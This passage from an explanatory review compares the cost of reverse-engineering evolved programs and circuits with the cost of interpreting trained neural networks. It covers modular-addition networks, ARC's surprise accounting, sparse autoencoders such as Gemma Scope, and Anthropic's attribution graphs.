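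They also replaced each of the program's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. EQU stopped working in 35 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so the program had no separate EQU module that someone could have studied on its own. (Researchers have since tried to evolve modular systems on purpose.)

This test needed only 60 altered programs, whereas populations in the same conditions went through an average of 12.2 million programs during evolution. That makes it an excellent shortcut for finding which parts are necessary, but it doesn't explain how they work together.

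The list of necessary instructions can also be too short. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and the same test found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions. The count of 17 seemed too low, because the shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19. Some instructions in the evolved program could replace each other, so removing either one did no harm and the test counted neither. Removing instructions in pairs would catch simple backups like these. For a program of 60 instructions, that takes 1,770 tests. Removing them in threes takes 34,220, and testing every combination would take about 10¹⁸.

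### Small controllers and their dynamics

Randall Beer, who studies the evolution of simple nervous systems in simulation, used mathematics to explain how the parts of an evolved system work together. His controllers are small neural networks that change continuously over time. The state yᵢ of each neuron follows the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The first term on the right pulls the state back towards zero, the sum is the influence of the other neurons, and Iᵢ is the input from the sensors. The function σ converts a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1. Evolution sets the connection strengths w, the offsets θ and the time constants τ, which determine how quickly each neuron responds.

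In a 2003 study, Beer analyzed a simulated agent that had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving left and right beneath them. It had seven distance sensors, five neurons in the middle and two that controlled its motors. The agent swung back and forth under an object before settling beneath it or moving away.

To explain this, Beer held the object in one position and calculated the state the network would settle into, and so the agent's final speed. He did this for many positions to make one map for circles and another for diamonds. As a real object falls, the agent's speed keeps changing towards the value on the map but lags behind it, because the neurons take time to respond. The lag and the differences between the two maps account for the agent's path. Beer also switched the object's shape partway through its fall, and found that the agent committed gradually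 to catching or avoiding it.

This explanation covers the network, the body and the object together, and does more than list their parts. It was possible because the equations were known exactly and the network was tiny. Testing ten values for each of five neurons takes 100,000 combinations, but fifty neurons would take 10⁵⁰. Better mathematics can avoid some of that search, though maps of larger networks are also much harder for people to read.

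Beer's earlier work with Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher on evolved leg controllers suggests another way to simplify a network. They described a walking rhythm as a sequence of nearly steady states, with certain groups of neurons switching together as the network moves from one state to the next. Such groups are useful units of explanation even when the wiring has no visible modules.

### When language models write the mutations

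More recent systems evolve ordinary source code, with a language model supplying the changes. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known one, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. The model reads a program and proposes an edit, an automatic test scores the result, and good programs become the starting points for further edits. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), traditional methods change a program's syntax at random, while a language model takes account of what the code means and can make coherent, structured changes.

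An evolved program can be very easy to read. One that AlphaEvolve produced helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that a job needs, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the machine's score is −(c + m + c/m + m/c). The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. A job that takes half of each gives a score of −3, while one that takes 80% of the processing capacity and 20% of the memory gives −5.25. DeepMind said it preferred this rule to a neural network trained for the same task partly because the rule is easy to interpret.

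Reading evolved code has also led to new mathematics. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, produced a program for constructing sets used to study how many points a high-dimensional grid can hold with no three in a line. Researchers reading the program noticed that one set stayed the same under rotations within four groups of three coordinates. They limited a new search to sets with similar symmetry, which saved computation and gave a better result than before.

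DeepMind selected these examples for publication, so they are weak evidence about the typical evolved program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied a broader sample of 121 runs of four systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They didn't measure readability, but several of their results are relevant to it. Bloat was modest. The best programs for the mathematical problems had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program, and those for programming contests hardly grew.

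Numerical constants in the mathematical programs increased more, by a factor of 1.70, and adjusting them was the most common type of edit. These constants can be as hard to explain as the 15.43 in Poli and colleagues' example. To see how much they contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their runs and tuned only the constants, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the full run. So most of the structure worth explaining in these programs had already appeared by the middle of the run, and much of the later evolution was tuning.

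They also asked the models to repeat 36 successful edits using the original prompts. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, but they typically recovered about three quarters of the score. Many details of an evolved program could therefore easily have been different, and someone explaining it needs to know which ones matter.

Readable code doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new inputs either. In the programming contests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, improving on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. Someone reading the code might spot the cause, but being able to read it doesn't show them where to look. It helps to restrict where changes can occur. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that, like AlphaEvolve, edits only marked blocks of code and leaves the rest as people wrote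 it.

### What made dissection cheap or expensive

Finding the parts that mattered took much less work than evolving the circuit or program in every case where researchers tried it. Thompson had 100 cells to test after an evolutionary run of about 250,000 tests. Even the largest Fibonacci tree had 131,159 places to test, compared with 50 million programs in the run that produced it. Working out what the parts did took more skill and time than finding them. How hard this was depended little on total size. A tree of 53,305 elements with 17 sensitive places may be easier to explain than 35 instructions that all depend on one another.

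Whether the evolved system was a physical circuit or software made the largest difference to the analysis. Thompson and Layzell couldn't rely on a diagram, a simulation or a copy built from other chips, because each left out the physical effect that the circuit used. They had to propose one effect after another and test each on the original chip. Trained neural networks usually run as software, like the Fibonacci trees, so the weights and the code that runs them determine every output, apart from small differences in rounding.

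Choosing a convenient medium does less to avoid the problem of redundancy, which misled the Avida researchers even though they could read and change every instruction. The only completely general remedy is to test all combinations of parts, which soon takes more computation than evolving the system did. Knowing how the parts work, as Beer did, can make most of those tests unnecessary.

The easiest aid to obtain was a record of a system's ancestors, since saving them adds little to the work of growing the system. In both Thompson's circuit and Avida, researchers used this record to find a mutation that they could hardly have identified from the final product. But researchers have to decide in advance to keep the record. If they don't, the only general way to recover it is to repeat the whole run with the same random choices, and for a circuit like Thompson's even that may not reproduce it.

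## How completely have small trained networks been explained?

Unlike an instruction in an evolved program, a single weight in a neural network has no fixed meaning by itself, so anyone who reverse-engineers a network must first work out what its internal numbers represent. Researchers have made the most progress with very small networks that perform simple mathematical tasks.

### Addition on a circle

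The standard example is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It has four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights in all. It outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

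The network adds numbers much as people add hours on a clock face. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, turning by a and then by b leads to the right place, even when the total goes past the top. The network represents each input a by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the coordinates of the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

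cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

From these it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) for each possible answer c. This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high at all of them.

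The first clue to this was the regular waves that appeared when the researchers plotted a neuron's activity against the two inputs. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that convert each input number into internal values. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant degree, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

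The researchers checked the explanation with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to see what changes. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The rest was therefore noise that slightly hurt the network's performance. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas increased the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

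The formulas fit the remaining 79 neurons less well, and the five cosines leave 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained. Still, this short account describes most of what the 227,000 weights do.

The explanation is less useful as a shortcut for predicting the network's answers or estimating its accuracy. Anyone can predict an answer by doing the addition, and running the network on all 12,769 possible pairs gives its exact accuracy. Training processed about 3,830 pairs 40,000 times, or roughly 150 million examples. A few Fourier transforms use very little computation by comparison, but Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

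### One task, several algorithms

Some of that effort carries over to other networks. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, all four networks used the same trigonometry. But they used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between networks, so someone would have to find them again for each one.

Small changes to a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. In some networks, they fixed the attention heads to give every position equal weight. The trigonometric identities require multiplying values from one input by values from the other, which attention makes easy. With the attention weights fixed, the networks used a different method, which the researchers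 called Pizza to distinguish it from the original Clock.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies on the same line, as does the midpoint of 7 and 9, and all three pairs have the same sum if we ignore multiples of 12. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

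This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for a Pizza logit has an extra factor that captures the problem:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first part is close to zero for nearly opposite inputs, so every answer gets a weak score. Using several circles compensates for this, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

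The two formulas can be hard to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula could have mistaken it for a good explanation with a few details missing.

The researchers also varied the strength of attention gradually and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. The wider the network, the more attention it took to produce a Clock. Many networks used neither. Among one-layer networks that added perfectly on pairs they hadn't seen in training, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have narrowly failed it, but some clearly arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which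 Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

A less detailed explanation may cover more networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders from dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number below 15. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one. For addition modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 have a spacing of 59/15, or about 4, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

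This saves work for anyone who has to explain a new adding network, because they know what to look for. But it leaves out how the neurons combine the two inputs, and we need to know that to predict that a Pizza network will struggle with nearly opposite numbers. So one explanation can serve many retrained networks, as long as nobody needs it to predict their individual mistakes. (*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the same question to other mathematical operations, where researchers have disagreed about which algorithm the networks use.)

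### Explanations that shorten a proof

Ablations test an explanation only on the inputs someone tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of whether an explanation makes it easier to prove that a network is accurate.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had about 8,300 weights and a single attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all four-number sequences.

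The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number nearly always dominates the output.

Each proof consists mainly of a calculation on the network's weights, which gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A mathematical argument shows that the calculation is valid for any network of this design, so the researchers only had to repeat the calculation, not the argument, for each of the 151 networks.

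The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This reduces the number of cases from about 64⁴ to a small multiple of 64³.

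Even shorter proofs use the mechanism itself. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so a proof can treat them all as the worst one among them instead of checking each separately. The following table gives the results for the main types:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
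| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows gives a tighter lower bound on a sum. Suppose one quantity depends on x and y, another depends on y and z, and we want the lowest possible value of their sum. Minimizing each separately takes less work, but the two minimums may occur at different values of y, so adding them can give a value lower than the sum can actually reach. If the second quantity hardly depends on z, we can move its average over z into the first quantity before finding the two minimums. This removes most of the mismatch, and here it doubled the guarantee with almost no extra work.

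According to these figures, the cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every sequence. The true saving is probably smaller, because the first row implies about 8 million operations per sequence, over a hundred times what we would expect from a network of this size at two operations per weight for each number in the sequence. Using the expected count, the saving is closer to 30,000 times.

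Sampling still takes less computation than a proof if you don't need a guarantee. If a network gets 63 random sequences right in a row, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 95.3%. At two operations per weight, this test takes about 4 million operations, an eighth as many as the cubic proof. The proof provides certainty, which matters most when someone might choose inputs to make the network fail.

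Errors with no known structure stopped the proofs from getting shorter. The head's preference for larger numbers accounts for almost all of its behaviour and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But this behaviour comes from multiplying several tables of weights together, and the researchers simplified each table first to save computation, which left a small error each time. A proof has to hold even if such errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

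A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but typically to about 10 if their directions are random. A proof can use the lower figure only if it gives a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. They also found that their guarantees were tighter for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant, so more faithful explanations do lead to tighter guarantees. However, they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks work.

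Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, looked for a reasonable estimate of a similar network's accuracy instead of a guaranteed lower bound. Such an estimate can treat unexplained errors as typical instead of assuming the worst. But it can be wrong, so researchers need another way to judge the reasoning behind it.

### Counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center's answer is *surprise accounting*, which it introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The method measures surprise in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 counts as one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 counts as eleven.

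Without an explanation, a list of numbers that is good at a task would be extremely surprising. An explanation replaces this surprise with smaller ones, such as a weight that happens to be positive or two quantities that happen to be almost equal. The total surprise is the sum of these and whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy once we know the explanation.

ARC compares this total with the amount of optimization that went into the network. If training in effect picked one network out of 2⁴⁰, it applied 40 bits of optimization, and an explanation with about 40 bits of surprise counts as a full understanding. In an explanation with 1,000 bits of surprise, many things that must have a common cause would be left as coincidences.

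The smallest network that ARC works through in *AlgZoo* has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. It has two neurons and reads the numbers x₀ and x₁ one after the other. The method is clearest in an idealised version, where every weight is +1 or −1. After the first number, the neurons hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). After the second, they hold max(0, x₁−x₀) and max(0, x₀−x₁). Unless the numbers are equal, exactly one of these is above zero, and which one determines the answer. The idealised network is therefore always right.

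The trained weights only approximate this, so ARC had to work out where they give the wrong answer. Each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the plane of all possible pairs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right whenever this difference has the correct sign.

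In four of the six wedges, the two coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, which contain the diagonal, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The remaining difference tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, which leaves a thin sliver of wrong answers at each end of the diagonal. Together the slivers cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full 2π, which accounts for the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

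Since this estimate is almost exact, nearly all the surprise is in the checks along the way:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 bits |
| Whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger, in 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| Coefficients equal to 1 part in 2,048, in 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC thinks 40 bits is a plausible match for the optimization that training applied, because the network could hardly be so accurate unless training had made those coefficients almost equal. But nobody has measured that optimization directly, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

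### Why checking every region stops working

Checking every wedge by brute force works here only because there are six of them. At every step, each neuron is either on or off, and each combination of these states can produce a different region with its own formula. The number of regions can therefore grow exponentially with depth, which for this kind of network is the number of inputs it reads. The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so it has 160 on-or-off states and up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations. Most of them probably never occur, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to check.

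It would also fail as an explanation. The length of the weights sets an upper limit on the bits of optimization, because training can't select a network more precisely than its weights specify it. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for this network is 13,824 bits. An explanation with one bit of surprise per region would exceed that limit after about 14,000 regions.

Symmetry can delay the problem. The next network in ARC's study has 32 weights and four neurons, and it finds the position of the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC noticed that parts of it were approximate mirror images of other parts, so one calculation could cover several regions. ARC used this to make two estimates of the network's accuracy, which took different amounts of computation and were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than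 with the first. It also used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### The network with 432 weights

The network with 432 weights does the same task with ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions for the earlier method, so ARC looked for features instead. The first was the running maximum in neurons 2 and 4.

Three more neurons build on it. Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third latest. Suppose the network has read 3, 5 and 1. Neuron 7 is 5 − 1 = 4, while neuron 6 leaves out the 5 and is 3 − 1 = 2. The difference shows that the number neuron 6 left out was the largest, by 2, which is useful because the network has to find the second largest.

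The pattern suggested a complete solution with ten such maximums, each leaving out a different number. ARC built this solution by hand, and it was right 99% of the time. But it needed 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a straightforward copy of it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the hand-built version. ARC also had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex.

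Most importantly, ARC couldn't turn what it understood into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling does this easily, since ten thousand runs take about 60 million operations and give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network, but says that matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough.

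It has therefore made this a public challenge. A single estimate could be right by luck, so entrants have to test their method on many noisy copies of the network. The noise changes the weights enough to alter the accuracy significantly. The method has to match sampling on average across these copies.

Several people have tried to explain the network. One found that the values in neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 very closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This finding comes mostly from observing the neurons rather than from deducing their behaviour from the network's weights.

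Martin Keane has gone further. He set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network got every answer right. With these simplified inputs, he could see how it keeps track of position. After a large number arrives, the network's internal state moves along a spiral, and the angle it has reached shows how long ago the number came, a bit like the clock in the adding network. A smaller adjustment shows whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. The set of active neurons also stays quite stable after a large input, so he could combine many steps into a single linear calculation.

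This is real progress in explaining how the network gets answers right. But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified inputs, so its 4.7% error rate must come from the eight numbers he removed. An estimate of accuracy has to explain the errors those numbers cause. Keane says there is definitely more to the picture than he understands so far, and his work does not yet include an estimate that competes with sampling.

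### Why other networks may be harder

As with evolved programs, size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The adding network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC is stuck on, yet its mechanism is much clearer. This is partly because Nanda and colleagues didn't hold themselves to the standard of accounting for every bit of surprise. But the adding network also has plenty of spare capacity. Forty-four of its neurons work with frequency 14 alone and have much the same role. In the 432-weight network, neurons may have to do several jobs at once.

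The tasks also made these networks easier to explain. Mathematicians had long known that Fourier transforms suit addition on a circle, but *A Toy Model of Universality* points out that these transforms are specific to that task. Nobody has a comparable tool ready for most of what a language model does.

Small tasks also make explanations easy to check. The adding network has 12,769 possible inputs and the networks that find the largest number have 16.8 million, so researchers can test an explanation on every input. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. A good explanation of such a model would save far more computation, but nobody could test it on every input. Nanda and colleagues note that one circuit was enough for their task, whereas larger models contain many larger circuits.

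ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the small networks trained on them. This seems right for complete explanations, but it's less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a language model has a particular dangerous tendency.

In all of these cases, the researchers also knew from the start what the network was supposed to compute. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, removed this advantage by publishing a small transformer and asking people to find both its mechanism and the rule that had generated its training labels. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a solution that found the mechanism but not the rule. The team argued that finding the rule from the network would be intractable, because the network had never learned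 it and reached its answers in some other way. Someone who knew the rule might have wasted a lot of time looking for it in the weights.

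## What does it cost to decompose a large language model, and how much is recovered?

The small networks in the previous section each did one narrow task. A language model uses the same weights to write Python, recall state capitals and refuse to write a scam email, and nobody has a list of the concepts it needs. Since about 2023, the usual approach has been to train a second network to extract such a list from the language model's activity. Training the second network takes computation, and the resulting list doesn't account for all of the activity.

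### More features than dimensions

After each layer, a language model's state at a given token is a list of numbers, known as the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its results to it. We can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and a feature as a direction in that space. The further the arrow extends in the "Texas" direction, the more active the Texas feature is.

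Only 3,584 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, and a large language model covers so many subjects that it presumably needs more features than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

Two random directions in this space typically overlap by only about 1/60. If 100 other features are active at the same strength, their overlaps partly cancel out and disturb the reading of any one feature by about 10/60, or 17%. If 10,000 are active, the disturbance is larger than the feature. So superposition works only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most features, such as one for Texas, are irrelevant to most sentences. Superposition would also explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret, because each one takes part in many features.

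### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used one on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They first ran the model on a large amount of text and recorded the activity x halfway through it. The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, calculates a strength for each feature i in a large dictionary:

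fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild the activity by adding the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

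Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, for a penalty of 7λ, or with a strength of 5 on the third, for a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with one feature, but it also shrinks that feature's strength. The loss for using the third direction at strength a is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the autoencoder gives a strength of 4.5 instead of 5. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

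Later designs avoid most of it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept only the k strongest features for each token and dropped the penalty. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set any feature strength below a learned threshold to zero and penalized the number of active features, regardless of their strength.

Someone still has to choose how many features may be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the error falls smoothly as this number rises, with no kink to suggest a natural choice. This is some evidence against a single correct decomposition. Features also tend to split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows.

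Many of the features are nonetheless easy to recognise. Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. They also held a feature for insecure code at five times its highest recorded strength while the model was running. The model then wrote a C program with a buffer overflow, where it had previously written a correct one. So this feature affects what the model does, at least at that strength.

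### The computing bill

Training a dictionary for one layer of a small model takes little computation. In 2023, it took under an hour on a single graphics processor. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one processor for a language model. Training a very large dictionary, or one for every part of the model, takes more computation.

Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind (2024), covers three places in each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B combined, along with a few layers of the 27B model. One of its standard dictionaries has 131,072 features. For the 9B model, a dictionary of that size has about 940 million weights, a tenth as many as the model. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so training on 8 billion tokens took about a day.

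They trained over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions that differ only in how many features are active. This took more than 20% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They saved about 20 pebibytes of recorded activity (a pebibyte is about a million gigabytes), because storing it for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once.

Decomposing the two models at every layer took roughly a seventh of the computation that training them did. Google trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that training took about 4.7 × 10²³ operations. The decomposition took about 6.3 × 10²², a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

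Templeton and colleagues' comparison from the same year was far less favourable. They thought they had probably fallen orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and said the field must find much more efficient algorithms.

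Gemma Scope's figure is for a useful sample of features, many of which overlap, whereas Anthropic's remark is about a complete list. A complete list takes a lot of compute because features for rare concepts tend to appear only in very large dictionaries. Part of Anthropic's difficulty was also wasted capacity, since about 65% of the 34 million features in its largest dictionary never responded to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which gave them more working features than Anthropic from a dictionary about half the size.

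The newest large project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million weights to 27 billion. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, about five times the 2024 figure, and training over a trillion weights, compared with about 44 billion in the five models combined.

That ratio is discouraging for anyone hoping for a description shorter than the model itself. The trillion includes many alternative dictionaries for the same places, but even one 131,072-feature dictionary at each of the 126 places in Gemma 2 9B would take around 120 billion weights, 13 times as many as the model has. Only the list of a dictionary's features that are active on a given token is short, often a hundred or so.

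### What the dictionary leaves out

We can test how much the autoencoder recovers by replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction partway through a run, running the later layers on it, and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activity in GPT-4 with their dictionary's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means wiping out the layer's activity and 100% means leaving it alone. But wiping out the activity is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. They preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the altered GPT-4. It was 10% of the computation that went into GPT-4.

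Both numbers measure the same damage, which came from replacing just one layer. Prediction improves very slowly as training grows, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments a tenfold cut in computation raised the loss by only about 12%. A small rise in loss can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a huge training run, and the model may lose the rare abilities that made it worth training at that size.

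Larger dictionaries help, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of the activity's variation that a GPT-4 dictionary fails to reproduce. With 128 features active at a time, it gives the following values:

| Features in the dictionary | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 34% |
| 17 million | 23% |
| 2.1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

The second dictionary is 128 times the size of the first, and the third is 128 times the size of the second. The first increase removes 11 percentage points of error and the second removes less than 4. The last two rows are extrapolations well beyond anything the researchers trained. Still, the formula fitted much better when it included some error that remains however large the dictionary gets, which they hadn't expected. They suggest that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure other than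 a sum of a few directions. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, which is the part of the model's activity that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They could predict about half of the error, and over 90% of its size, with a simple linear formula applied to the original activity, so the error is not pure noise. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that certain kinds of text are hard for the method whatever the autoencoder's size. The other half of the error may be of a different kind. A more careful search for the right features at each token hardly reduced it, while information from an earlier layer's autoencoder reduced it more.

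The percentages also depend on which tokens researchers count. A few tokens produce enormous activity, and *Gemma Scope* leaves out the markers at the start and end of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines several public collections, including Qwen Scope, a newer one for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen Scope filters out activity above an unspecified cutoff, so the paper's researchers tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. These differences make scores from different collections hard to compare.

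### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how one feature leads to another as a model answers a single prompt. A list of active features doesn't show these connections.

The graphs use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, while a transcoder receives the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, again using a few features from a large dictionary. According to the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), this helps because the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant, if we hold the attention patterns fixed. These effects add up, so we can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

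To make a graph, researchers run the model on a prompt, record the attention patterns and the active features, and calculate all the contributions. They add the transcoder's errors to the graph as separate, unexplained nodes. A program then removes everything that had little influence on the answer. A person reads what remains, groups similar features and names the groups.

In one example, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital city. Together, these features pushed the model towards "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California,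 and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, at least in part. It also helps predict what the model will do if someone changes that step, which observing the original answer would not. But the graph is not a shortcut to the answer itself, because making it requires running the model first.

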